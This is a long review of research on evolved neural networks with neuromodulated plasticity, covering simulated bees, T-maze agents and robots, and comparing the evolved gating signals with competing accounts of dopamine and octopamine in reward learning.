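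The gate opens for good and bad flowers alike, so something else must determine the direction of learning. The published weights of the recorded bee suggest that the sign of the output neuron's activity does this. At landing, the neuron receives 9.56 from the landing signal and −14.66 times the reward. Ignoring the colours' small contribution, these cancel when the reward is about 0.65. A larger reward makes the output negative and a smaller one makes it positive. Because the bee's learning rule has A = −0.79, a negative output strengthens the connection from the colour in view and a positive output weakens it. A stronger connection makes the bee more likely to keep its heading when it next sees that colour.

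The dividing line between good and bad also moves. The landing and reward connections lead to the same output neuron as the colour connections, so they all change together. With the gate fully open, an empty flower reduces the landing weight from 9.56 to about 8.91, which lowers the dividing line from 0.65 to about 0.61. A reward of 0.8 would raise the line to about 0.72. The bee's standard for a good flower therefore follows its recent rewards, which could explain how it learned in a field where no flower held more than 0.3. This is calculated from the starting weights, not measured. Soltoggio and colleagues state only that the reward input corrects the weights according to a good or bad surprise.

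The networks reached this result without the subtraction built into Niv and colleagues' model, which relied on a colour disappearing at landing. Only about 10% of them used the colour-change inputs. All 225 used the reward input, and 220 used the landing signal.

### Single and double mazes

The 2008 study tested whether modulation still helps when a task requires more memory. It used the single T-shaped maze described earlier and a double maze, in which each arm leads to another junction, so there are four ends. One end holds a reward of 1.0 and the other three hold 0.2. An agent makes 200 trips, and the large reward moves about every 50 trips.

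The agent also has to find its way home after each reward by making the opposite turns in reverse order. If it turned left twice to reach the reward, it must turn right twice to get back. If it turned left and then right, it must do the same to return. Every complete trip in the double maze therefore contains two left turns and two right turns, in an order that depends on where the reward is. Soltoggio and colleagues deducted 0.4 for a crash, such as turning in a corridor or failing to turn at a junction, and 0.3 for failing to return home.

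The agent gets very little sensory information. One input signals that it has reached a junction, but no input identifies which one. Soltoggio explains that this was deliberate. In preliminary experiments with robots, a light in the corridor showed which way to turn later, and some robots evolved to move to the wall where the light was and follow that wall around the corner. They seemed to remember the light, but their position held the information. The simplified maze has no walls to follow, so the network has to remember.

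An agent that visits the four ends of the double maze at random, without crashing, collects about 80 over its life. The best possible average is 195.2 out of 200, because the agent must search for the larger reward four times, once at the start and once after each of the reward's three moves. An efficient search tries the ends one after another and wastes zero to three trips, 1.5 on average. Each wasted trip loses 0.8, the difference between the rewards, so each search loses 1.2 on average, and the four searches together reduce the total by 4.8.

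The experimenters compared fixed-weight networks, plastic networks with a constant gate, and plastic networks with modulatory neurons. They evolved each type 50 times in each maze, then tested the best agent from each run over 100 new lives. Fixed-weight networks did far worse than plastic ones. Modulatory neurons gave plastic networks only a small advantage in the single maze but a large one in the double maze, where the modulated networks came close to the best possible score.

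Soltoggio reports a repetition of the double-maze experiment in which a score of 180 counted as a solution. Networks with modulatory neurons reached that score in 47 of 50 runs, and plastic networks without them did so in 4 of 50. A few networks without modulatory neurons could therefore do the task, but evolution seldom found them. The exact scores depend on population size, mutation rates and other settings. When Soltoggio and colleagues varied these in preliminary runs, the modulated networks kept their advantage, though its size changed.

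The successful agents explored and then settled. In a test of 80 trips, where the large reward moved every 20 trips, one agent tried different ends until it found the reward, returned to that end on every trip, and began searching again once the reward had moved.

### Storing the next turn

Many of the modulated networks had a direct connection from the junction input to the output neuron. Soltoggio found that a negative weight on this connection sent the agent left at the next junction and a positive weight sent it right. For the agent to turn left and then right, the network had to change the weight from negative to positive between the two junctions.

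Such a change could happen in a single update in the successful network described earlier, where η = −94.6 and C = −0.38. The product of those numbers is about 36, so each update adds 36 times the gate times the output neuron's activity to every plastic connection leading into that neuron. Suppose, using invented values, that the agent has just turned left with an output of −0.9, the gate is −0.5, and a weight is −8. The update of about +16 would change the weight to +8, and the agent would turn right at the next junction.

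Recordings from two networks are consistent with this. Soltoggio found that in a network that had solved a double maze without the return journey, the modulatory neuron was normally silent in the corridors and became strongly active at each junction. Its activity did not change when the agent collected the large reward, but became negative when the agent collected a small one. In a differently wired network that had solved the maze with the return journey, one of the two modulatory neurons behaved the same way with the signs reversed.

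Soltoggio calls this a "surprise signal". The name fits the response to reward better than the response to junctions, which the agent meets on every trip. Even for reward, the recordings don't show whether the neuron responds to a reward that is smaller than expected or to any small reward. Telling these apart would require recording the neuron when the agent already expects a reward of 0.2.

In the maze networks, however, the modulatory neuron distinguishes a large reward from a small one. The bee's modulatory neuron is almost equally active after a good flower and a bad one, and the bee's output neuron determines the direction of learning. Both arrangements evolved from the same basic components, and the experimenters did not specify in either case what the modulatory neuron should respond to.

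### What happened when neurons could only disappear

Neither high scores nor a large number of modulatory neurons is enough to show that those neurons were responsible for the scores. By the end of evolution in the double maze, modulatory neurons outnumbered standard ones even in populations where the program had disconnected modulation from learning. In those populations, random insertion and duplication had added modulatory neurons that did nothing.

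Soltoggio and colleagues therefore continued evolution for another thousand generations with insertion and duplication turned off. Mutation could still delete neurons at the old rate of 6% per generation, so a line of descent would undergo roughly 60 deletions. The modulatory neurons all disappeared where modulation had no effect on learning, but an average of about two per network survived where it did.

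Those last neurons probably persisted because agents that lost them collected less reward and left fewer descendants. The comparison populations show that a thousand generations were enough to remove useless neurons, so lack of time does not explain why these survived. The test shows that losing them was harmful, but not what they were doing.

### What happened when modulation stopped

The experimenters disabled the modulatory neurons in successful networks that had finished evolving, to find out what those neurons did. The agents still went straight along corridors and turned at junctions, and they crashed no more often than before. But most could now turn only left or only right, so they could not get home, and none could learn where the large reward was.

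The disabled agents may have lost one turning direction because modulation normally resets the weight that stores the next turn. Without the reset, an agent repeats the same turn at every junction. If so, the agents had come to rely on modulation both to remember rewards and to make any trip that required left and right turns, even to a reward that never moved.

Soltoggio likens the disabled agents' failure to seek reward to anhedonia, a loss of pleasure or interest in rewarding things. A simpler explanation is that an agent which always turns the same way could not pursue a reward effectively, however much it "wanted" one.

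The disabled networks generally scored lower than networks that had evolved without modulation. Evolution had produced a different design that depended on the modulatory neurons. If those neurons had only refined an ordinary plastic network, removing them should have left a network about as good as the ordinary ones. An ablation shows what a finished network relies on, but a network evolved under other conditions might have done the same job in another way.

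In *Evolvability of Neuromodulated Learning for Robots*, Dürr, Mattiussi and colleagues (2008) ran a related test with a more realistic body. They evolved networks for a simulated wheeled robot in a single maze, where it had to use infrared distance sensors to avoid the walls. The rewards were 10 and 1, and they swapped places about halfway through each five-minute trial. As in the bees' networks, only connections to modulated neurons could change.

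When modulation could affect every connection, some of the ten runs produced nearly optimal robots, but others produced robots that kept collecting the small reward. When the experimenters kept the weights of the infrared sensors' connections fixed for life, all ten runs produced nearly optimal robots. The robots used these sensors to avoid walls, a task that stays the same throughout life, so learning could only disturb it.

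Dürr and colleagues then switched off all plasticity in the ten robots with protected sensor connections. All ten did much worse because they could no longer change strategy when the reward moved. Of the ten robots that had evolved without the protection, eight did worse. The other two had been the weakest to begin with and had evolved to make no use of modulation.

When the experimenters also froze only the infrared connections in these unprotected robots, performance did not drop significantly in nine of the ten. Most of the robots that used modulation had therefore evolved their own way to keep it from affecting wall avoidance. Random mutations could easily undo that separation, which is probably why evolution was more reliable when the experimenters imposed it.

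## When does evolved modulation help, and can agents do without it?

Soltoggio and colleagues concluded from their maze experiments that modulatory neurons let a network work in a different way that evolves more easily, but do not give it abilities that ordinary plasticity could never provide. The four unmodulated networks that solved the double maze support this view. How much modulation helps evolution is harder to say, because it depends on the task, the genome, the selection method and the alternatives open to the network.

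### Ordinary plasticity in the same tasks

Soltoggio's *Neural Plasticity and Minimal Topologies for Reward-based Learning*, also from 2008, is the most direct test of whether agents can do without a gate. It used the same learning rule but left out the gate and the constant term D. The remaining terms, A (joint activity), B (sending neuron) and C (receiving neuron), give seven possible rules, alone or combined. Soltoggio evolved networks with each rule 30 times on each of four tasks. Two tasks used the single maze, one with the trip home and one without. In the other two, bees foraged either in one field of constant flowers or in four successive fields, three of which included variable flowers.

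| Terms in the rule | Maze, one way | Maze with return | Bees, one field | Bees, four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | failed | good | fell short |
| B | failed | failed | failed | fell short |
| C | solved | good, with difficulty | failed | fell short |
| A and B | failed | failed | good | fell short |
| A and C | solved | solved | solved | fell short |
| B and C | solved | solved | failed | fell short |
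| A, B and C | solved | solved | solved | solved |

The full rule solved all four tasks without a gate, using the smallest possible networks. In the four-field task, every successful network consisted of only the output neuron, and these networks averaged between four and five connections.

Soltoggio suggests that timing explains why the bees need term A and the maze agents need term C. A bee keeps its output high while it approaches a colour and while it lands, so its choice coincides with the reward and term A can link the two. A maze agent turns, then lowers its output to go straight before it reaches the reward, so its output no longer reflects its choice when the reward arrives.

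A network without a gate can still learn more at some moments than at others. Dürr and colleagues point out that one input can control learning at another input's connection by changing the activity of the neuron they share. Suppose a neuron receives a cue of 1 through a weight of 0.5 and a reward signal through a weight of 3, and the rule is purely Hebbian with a learning rate of 0.1. Without a reward, the neuron's activity is about 0.24 and the cue's weight grows by 0.024. With a reward of 1, its activity is about 0.94 and the weight grows by 0.094, almost four times as much.

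However, the reward has also changed the neuron's output. If this were the output neuron of a maze agent, the command would have changed from "straight on" to "turn right". A modulatory neuron avoids this conflict because it changes the target's learning rate without changing its activity. The conflict probably does little harm to a bee, which has already landed and stopped steering when the reward arrives. It should matter more in the double maze, where the network may have to reset its next turn while still steering through the current one.

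Soltoggio concludes that agents can solve the bee tasks and the single maze without modulation, but says they might need it for longer sequences of actions, as in the double maze.

### Memory held in activity

Networks with loops can also adapt with fixed weights, so the review *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks for Online Learning* (2012) distinguishes "adaptive" from "plastic".

A neuron that feeds its output back to itself can store one of two facts. If it has the activity function of the maze networks and a self-connection of 4, it settles at about 0.96 or −0.96 and stays there when it has no other input. A single input of −8 moves it from the upper value to the lower one, and it stays there after the input ends. If the upper value makes the agent turn left and the lower value makes it turn right, the neuron can store the location of the reward.

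Such a memory is useful only if the neuron's self-connection is stronger than 2. At 1.5, the neuron loses at least a quarter of its activity at every step, so the memory fades before the next trip. The network must also produce a pulse after a disappointing reward, negative if the neuron is at the upper value and positive if it is at the lower one. These requirements may explain why fixed-weight networks did so badly in the maze experiments, although nothing in the task rules such networks out.

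Modulated networks can also have recurrent connections, so a successful one may hold some of its memories in its activity rather than its weights. In *Born to Learn*, Soltoggio and colleagues list as an open question whether memories and skills are best stored in connections, patterns of activity, or both.

### Gating activity instead of learning

Modulation can also act on the current activity of neurons without changing their weights. In *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues (2021) evolved agents of this kind on a 19 × 19 grid divided by a river. Each agent has to collect two objects, one from each bank. To cross, it needs a bridge, which is made by dropping two stones into the same river cell. Using stones lowers an agent's score, so an agent that builds the bridge alone scores 0.7, while one that uses another agent's bridge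 scores 1.0. In the harder version of the task, an agent that steps into the water without a stone drowns.

A network with 18 hidden neurons converts what the agent senses into goals, such as approaching stones or avoiding water. Mutation can turn any hidden neuron into a modulatory one, which sends out nothing whenever the total of its inputs is negative. The agents do not learn during their lives. Barnes and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times, with and without modulatory neurons, and recorded how often the best agent reached its goal after 500,000 generations:

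| Situation | Without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, safe river | 40% | 85% |
| Alone, dangerous river | 37% | 77% |
| Two agents, safe river | 61% | 97% |
| Two agents, dangerous river | 68% | 94% |
| Alone at first, then two agents, dangerous river | 73% | 99% |

Some of the success in shared worlds came from exploiting the other agent. When two agents evolved together at the dangerous river, 50% of the gated agents crossed a bridge they had not helped build, compared with 36% of the ungated agents.

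The gated populations also evolved less steadily. The best agent's fitness changed more often between generations, and the total change over a run was larger. For two agents at the safe river, the median number of changes was 356 with gating and 75.5 without. For a single agent at the dangerous river, it was 10 with gating and 4 without. Barnes and colleagues suggest that mutations can suddenly strengthen or weaken a gate's effect, and that each agent also has to cope with changes in its partner. Stopping a gated run at an arbitrary generation therefore gives a less predictable result, even though the gated agents' final scores were higher and varied less between runs.

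The experiment is weaker evidence for modulation than it appears from the table. Each gate depends on the neuron's own inputs, not on a signal from elsewhere. A neuron that blocks negative totals also closely resembles the rectifier, a standard component of artificial networks, so the ungated agents may have done worse simply because their neurons were less versatile.

The task also differs from those of the bees and the maze agents because the agent can sense what it needs to know. One input indicates whether it is carrying a stone, and another whether a bridge is half built. Gating can then select the appropriate evolved behaviour. But this network has no loops and its weights never change, so it could not store which arm of a maze gave the most reward on the last trip.

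Gating can deal with moving rewards if the network also stores which connections are in use. In a *Neural Networks* paper, Vassiliades and Christodoulou built such networks from "switch neurons", with a modulatory pathway that systematically tries the possible arrangements of the neurons' incoming connections. The networks behaved optimally in T-mazes and in association tasks whose correct answers changed. Because the researchers designed the wiring, the results show that the approach can work, but not that evolution would easily find it.

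### Why evolution overlooks learning

Evolution can fail to find agents that learn, with or without neuromodulation. *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search* (Risi, Hughes and Stanley, 2010) describes learning as deceptive to evolve. Early in a run, a fixed behaviour can raise an agent's fitness more easily than the beginnings of learning can, so selection favours the fixed behaviour and the population gets stuck with it.

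In the single maze, an agent that alternates between left and right collects no more reward on average than one that always turns left. The alternating agent is closer to learning because it can already turn both ways, but this doesn't raise its fitness. If the mutation that made it alternate also causes an occasional crash, selection will remove it.

Novelty search avoids the trap by ignoring fitness and selecting agents that behave differently from others. In a typical version, the experimenter summarises each agent's behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the arm it visited on each trip. An agent's score is the distance between its list and the most similar lists from present and past agents. The first agent to alternate would score well, and some of its descendants might develop another new behaviour, such as changing arms only after a small reward.

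*How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* (Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues, 2009) found that novelty search did significantly better than selection for fitness in a T-maze with adjustable deceptiveness. The 2010 study extended the analysis to several reward-based tasks and found that novelty search discovered behaviours that fitness-based search missed and that could serve as stepping stones to learning.

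Novel behaviour need not involve learning, however. An agent that follows an elaborate fixed sequence of turns may be new to the population and still ignore reward. Novelty search probably works best when there are few enough distinguishable behaviours for it to find agents that learn.

These results matter for modulation because Soltoggio and colleagues compared modulated and unmodulated networks under selection for fitness. If modulation helps mainly by making learners easier for evolution to find, its advantage could shrink or grow under another method of selection. Evolving both kinds of network in the double maze with novelty search would test this.

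### Protecting old skills

Modulation can also hinder evolution. Dürr and colleagues attribute this problem in their robots to the order in which skills are likely to evolve. Wall avoidance needs no learning, so it tends to appear early. The circuit that learns where the large reward is must then connect to a network that already works, and it can damage that network.

Dürr and colleagues evolved robots with full plasticity in the sensor connections, robots with none, and robots in which those connections changed at half the normal rate. The half-rate robots scored between the other two groups. The researchers doubt that a person could work out the right restrictions for a more complex robot by inspection. They recommend letting evolution divide the network into modules that modulatory signals can reach separately.

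Later research applied the same idea to catastrophic forgetting. If two skills use the same connections, practising one can destroy the other, but a gate that lets only one module learn at a time leaves the rest of the network intact. Barnes and colleagues, who include Kai Olav Ellefsen, describe two such studies. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) penalised connections, which favoured modular networks. When modulation regulated their learning, these networks learned better and forgot less. Velez and Clune (2017) evolved modulatory signals that changed learning rates and helped networks divide a problem into subtasks that interfered less with each other.

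Together with the robot experiments, these studies suggest that the benefit of a gate depends on where it acts. A modulatory signal that reaches the whole network can still control when the network learns, but it does not protect an old skill from being overwritten during that learning.

### How much change makes learning worthwhile

Learning of any kind helps only in some environments. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) examines which ones. Its simplest agent is a single neuron that predicts the value of food from its ingredients and then receives the true value, with some noise. Each ingredient is worth between −1 and 1, and at every step the environment may switch between two sets of values. Evolution sets the learning rate and the plasticity rule's eight coefficients, four of which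 multiply the reward. Because the experimenters built reward into the rule, the study is about the value of plasticity rather than the evolution of modulatory neurons.

A simplified case shows what is at stake. Suppose that food has one ingredient, worth 1 in one environment and 1 − 2d in the other. An agent that never learns does best to expect the average, 1 − d. It is always wrong by d, so its squared error is d². Another agent expects whatever value it last observed. This agent is wrong by 2d after a switch and otherwise wrong only because of noise. If a switch occurs with probability p at each step and the noise has variance σ², its average squared error is 4pd² + σ². Copying the last observation therefore beats the fixed guess only if

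4pd² + σ² < d²

With d = 1, p = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the copying agent's error is 0.29 and the fixed agent's is 1. With d = 0.3 and the same p and σ, the copying agent's error is about 0.25 and the fixed agent's is only 0.09, so ignoring experience works better. If p is above 0.25, the copying agent has the larger error even without noise.

The evolved agents could learn at intermediate rates, and these rates followed the same pattern. They evolved to learn faster when the two environments differed more and slower when rewards were noisier. In some cases with similar environments and noisy rewards, the learning rate was about zero. As switches became more frequent, the learning rate first rose, because the agent had less time to benefit from each environment, and then fell, eventually to zero.

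The task also influenced the form of the rule. When the agent had to predict the value of food, evolution settled on

change in weight = η × amount of the ingredient × (reward − prediction)

The last factor is a prediction error, which also drives learning when Niv and colleagues' bees land. When the agent instead had to decide whether to eat, a different rule evolved, which compared the reward with a threshold that depended on the agent's decision.

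Giannakakis and colleagues then connected the predicting neuron to a larger network that steered a moving agent towards food, and many different rules now worked. In some agents the learned weights had the wrong sign, so good food produced a negative output, but these agents foraged just as well because the steering network had evolved to approach food when the output was negative. A learned weight, like a gate, can therefore have either sign and work equally well. The evolved rules became more regular when the researchers reduced the predicting neuron's output to yes or no. The same team continued this work in *Network bottlenecks and task structure control the evolution of interpretable learning rules* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2024).

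### Larger tasks

Researchers have tested most evolved learners on only a few small tasks. In *Automated Generation of Environments to Test the General Learning Capabilities* (2014), Coleman, Blair and Clune objected to drawing general conclusions from so few. They noted that evolved agents often ran through a short list of fixed behaviours until one worked. They therefore generated environments automatically, varying the number of possible configurations, the number of available actions and the length of a trial. When they compared fixed-weight, plastic and modulated networks across these environments, they found differences that would not have been obvious from a single environment.

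In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave modulated networks images instead of simple signals. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, reduced each 144-pixel image to 16 numbers. An evolved controller with the same kind of modulatory neurons as the 2008 maze networks received these numbers. The agent moved through a branching tree with four ends, one of which held the reward. All the junctions looked alike, so the agent had to keep track of its position. It made 100 trips, and the reward moved once, between the 35th and 65th trips.

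The controller had no reward input, and the only sign of success was a bright square in the image at the rewarded end. Because the square meant reward in every generation, evolution could encode the ability to recognise it in the genome, leaving agents to learn only where the reward was. In some networks, particular neurons responded to the square. Populations of 600 evolved nearly perfect performance within 200 generations, and populations of 800 did so in a tree with eight ends. The approach also worked in a double maze in the video game Minecraft, where the agent saw first-person colour images and the goal changed twice in 50 trips.

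Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues compared their evolved agents in the four-end tree with three hand-designed systems trained by other methods. One of them, RL², keeps its weights fixed while it acts and stores what it learns in the activity of a recurrent network. With only images as input, all three did worse than the evolved agents. When RL² also received the reward, its own last action and a signal that the trip had ended, it performed optimally. Storing memories in network activity was therefore enough for this task, given the right inputs. The experiment did not test evolved controllers without modulation, so it cannot show how much the modulatory neurons contributed.

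*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Self-Modifying Neural Networks* (Schmidgall, 2020) used a robot with far more to control. The simulated robot has four legs, 12 joints and 111 sensory inputs, and one randomly chosen leg stops working at the start of each session. Each connection in its network has a fixed part and a plastic part, which changes by the product of the two neurons' activities and a modulatory signal. A small additional network calculates this signal from the main network's activity. The experimenter chose this arrangement, and an evolutionary method tuned the numbers in it.

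In tests over 100 episodes with five trained models of each type, the evolved modulated networks consistently outperformed evolved networks with fixed weights. They also outperformed modulated networks trained by a gradient-based method, and took about 215 minutes to train instead of 969. But the comparison did not include plastic networks with a constant gate, so the benefit might come from plasticity alone. The leg damage also stays the same throughout a session, so the robot, unlike a maze agent whose reward moves, never has to undo what it has learned.

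Evolved modulated networks can thus handle images and many-jointed bodies, but neither experiment shows that they need the gate. The double maze remains the clearest evidence that modulation has an advantage over ordinary plasticity. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, reward alone was a sufficient gate for the movement tasks. A larger body or richer senses may therefore matter less than whether the agent has to learn when it receives no reward, as the maze agents do at every junction.

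## Do evolved modulators do what dopamine does?

Neuroscientists agree that dopamine matters for learning about rewards, but they disagree about what its signals mean. Some think dopamine carries a prediction error. Others think it makes animals pursue rewards, sets how much they learn from each experience, or marks events whose causes are worth learning. More than one of these accounts may be right, because dopamine neurons differ from one another and act on many parts of the brain.

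Whether evolved modulators do what dopamine does depends on which account of dopamine is used. The gate that Soltoggio and colleagues recorded in a simulated bee in 2007 looks most like a signal that sets the rate of learning. The response most like a prediction error came from an ordinary neuron in the same bee.

### Prediction error

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a cue predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue along with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although the outcome followed it just as closely. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) treats this effect, called blocking, as key evidence that animals learn when an outcome violates a prediction, not merely when two events occur close together.

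Temporal difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, applies the same idea from moment to moment. Each situation has a value, which is the reward the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. At each step the algorithm calculates

error = reward + d × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old situation)

where d is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose that a tone sounds at unpredictable times and a reward of 1 always follows it. Ignoring the discount, the first reward produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the agent has learned that the tone is worth 1, the tone produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 and the reward produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the reward fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

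In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave this way. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward. These neurons kept firing at the same rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward did not come.

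Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. Researchers genetically altered neurons so that light would activate them, a technique called optogenetics. When they stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, the rats learned about the cue they would otherwise have ignored. Briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the effect of a disappointing outcome.

The pattern does not hold for all dopamine neurons. Dudhabhate and Costa report that it is clearest in the mesolimbic pathway, which runs from the midbrain to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Even there, dopamine release can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Theorists can explain the climb by adjusting how value grows as the reward gets closer. It is harder to explain why dopamine contributes to learning when there is no reward, or why dopamine neurons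 respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. Some researchers therefore think dopamine signals errors in many kinds of predictions, including ones unrelated to value.

### Wanting

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine's main role is in "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on an animal. They distinguish this from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. Their best-known evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they made the same lip and tongue movements as normal rats when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths.

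Experiments that increase dopamine activity also support a link between dopamine and motivation. *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* (Li, Milling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons together with a neutral cue and gave no reward. The cue acquired motivational value, and the rats began to approach it. But this result does not separate wanting from learning, since the rats may have approached the cue because of something they learned about it through the dopamine activity.

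A more direct test is whether a burst of dopamine changes what an animal is doing at that moment. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) reports that extra dopamine stimulation at a learned cue did not change how much mice licked on that trial, which was about 2.3 times a second with or without it. The researchers caution that the result may not apply in other settings, and *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that short bursts of dopamine do drive responses to cues.

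### The rate of learning

Coddington and colleagues propose that dopamine determines how much an animal learns from an experience, while a separate error determines what it learns. They trained thirsty mice with a half-second tone, followed a second later by sweetened water. The mice gradually learned to prepare by licking before the water came. The mice with the largest dopamine responses to the water in the first 100 trials prepared least by trials 700 to 800. If dopamine were the error that drives this learning, they should have prepared most. The comparison involved only nine mice.

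A second experiment distinguished the two roles more directly. The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked in advance, and six only on trials when they had not. If dopamine rewarded whatever the mouse had just done, the first group should have learned to lick more in advance. Instead, the first group ended up licking less in advance than the second.

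The explanation depends on the kind of error involved. In Coddington and colleagues' model, the error reflects how quickly the mouse collects the water compared with how quickly it expected to. A mouse that has already begun licking can hardly improve on its expectation, so its error tends to be slightly negative. Suppose that the error is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so the tendency to lick in advance changes by −0.02. If dopamine doubles the rate, the change becomes −0.04 and the mouse learns to lick less. If dopamine instead added 0.5 to the error, the change would be 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03 and the mouse would learn to lick more. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

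Much stronger stimulation reversed the result. When Coddington and colleagues gave four new mice a larger and longer burst after advance licking, the mice licked more, as expected if dopamine signals a prediction error. Many laboratories use stimulation of about this strength, so some of the evidence that dopamine acts as an error may come from unnaturally large signals. But the evidence that it acts as a learning rate comes from small groups of mice learning one simple task.

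### Looking back for causes

The accounts so far assume that animals learn what follows a cue. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals instead work backwards from a reward to learn what usually comes before it. The two directions can give different answers. Suppose a tone sounds ten times and sugar always follows, but sugar also arrives 30 times without the tone. The tone predicts sugar perfectly, but it preceded only 10 of the 40 sugar deliveries. In this model, dopamine marks events whose causes the animal should learn, and the animal then converts the backward association into a prediction.

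They compared this model with temporal difference learning in 11 tests. In the simplest, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, once every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, whereas a prediction error should start at its largest and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so learning that sugar was good does not fully explain the growth.

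In another test, the researchers permanently lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from three seconds to nine. Temporal difference learning predicts that dopamine will dip when the reward fails to arrive after three seconds. They found no dip, although dopamine did fall in a separate experiment in which the reward never came. Dopamine therefore responded differently to late and omitted rewards, so a comparison with dopamine has to specify which kind is involved.

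The same laboratory has since reported another finding that it explains with the backward-looking model. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice identical pairings of a tone and sugar, with either 60 or 600 seconds between pairings. Mice with the short gap needed about 94 pairings to learn and those with the long gap about nine, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many pairings in the long-gap group. Standard temporal difference models treat the learning rate as a free setting and do not predict that it rises in proportion to the time between rewards.

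The main challenge to the backward-looking account came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of a cue and a reward. Licking and the dopamine response to the original cue declined when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when another cue signaled them. Qian and colleagues regard this as evidence against the backward-looking model, because both kinds of extra reward reduce the share of rewards that the original cue precedes. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the results reaffirm the prediction-error account if one considers what the animal believes is happening and when.

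*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) calls that interpretation premature. Mice may treat two cues that precede the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, every cued reward would still strengthen the general association between cues and reward, which would protect the original cue's association.

Other work is adding biological detail to the older account. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes an October 2025 preprint from Naoshige Uchida's group, which found that midbrain dopamine neurons calculate the error from the signals of a single type of neuron in the striatum. The dispute was still open in May 2026, when Dudhabhate and Costa predicted that researchers would either substantially improve the temporal difference framework or abandon it.

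### Real bees use octopamine

For a simulated bee, octopamine may be a better comparison than dopamine. Niv and colleagues note that the bee neurons whose activity resembles that of mammalian dopamine neurons release octopamine.

In 2026, researchers measured four chemicals in the brains of living honeybees while the bees learned that an odour predicted sugar. The team included Read Montague, whose hand-built bee inspired the evolved ones. Virginia Tech's *What can honey bee brain chemistry teach us about human learning?* reports that some bees learned after three pairings, others needed up to eight, and some did not learn during the experiment. The balance between octopamine and a related chemical, tyramine, predicted which bees would learn and how fast. Dopamine and serotonin did not show this pattern, and both declined gradually during training in the bees that learned.

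The octopamine and tyramine signal already predicted learning when a bee first smelled the odour, before any sugar had followed it, so it could not have been an error in predicting the sugar. It looks more like a measure of how ready the bee was to learn, which is closer to a gate. But the measurements came from one early processing centre for smell, and they don't show that the signal causes learning. Dopamine may well have a different role elsewhere in the bee's brain.

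### Three tests of the evolved signals

The standard tests for a prediction error use unexpected, fully predicted and omitted rewards. The published recording of the 2007 bee covers only some of these cases. It runs from flight 48 to flight 59, in a field where one colour always held 0.8 microlitres and the other 0.3, with the colours swapping roles at flight 51. The bee therefore received both rewards it had reason to expect and disappointing ones. The modulatory neuron reached its maximum at landing in both cases, whereas a prediction error would have been near zero for the expected rewards and negative for the disappointing ones.

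No flower in that field was empty, so the gate's response to an omitted reward has to be inferred from the wiring. Landing excites the modulatory neuron with a weight of 1.95, and reward inhibits it with a weight of −0.3. A reward of 0.8 subtracts only 0.24 from the landing signal. An empty flower would subtract nothing, so the gate should open at least as far as it does at a full flower.

Soltoggio and colleagues plotted the modulatory signal, the reward and the weights of the colour connections, but not the activity of the output neuron, so its error-like response is also an inference. As calculated earlier from the starting weights, a reward above about 0.65 should make this neuron's output negative, and a smaller reward should make it positive. This is the opposite of dopamine's direction, but the difference does not matter because the bee's learning rule reverses it again.

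However, the output neuron is a crude error detector. With the starting weights, a reward of 0.8 drives the output almost to −1, while rewards of 0.3 and 0 both drive it almost to 1. The output therefore shows whether a flower was better or worse than the current standard, but mostly not by how much. If the same reward keeps coming, the standard moves towards it and the response should shrink, as dopamine's does. But the weights also decay slowly during flight, which works against this, so the response may never disappear.

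The standard is also nearly the same for every flower. Even a difference of 0.8 between the two colour weights, about the full range marked on the published graph, would shift the dividing line by only 0.8 / 14.66, or about 0.05 microlitres. The simulated bee's output neuron should therefore respond almost identically to 0.8 microlitres from a colour that has been giving good rewards and from one that has been giving poor ones. It compares a reward with the bee's recent experience in general, whereas the dopamine response in the monkeys disappeared because a particular cue had predicted the reward.

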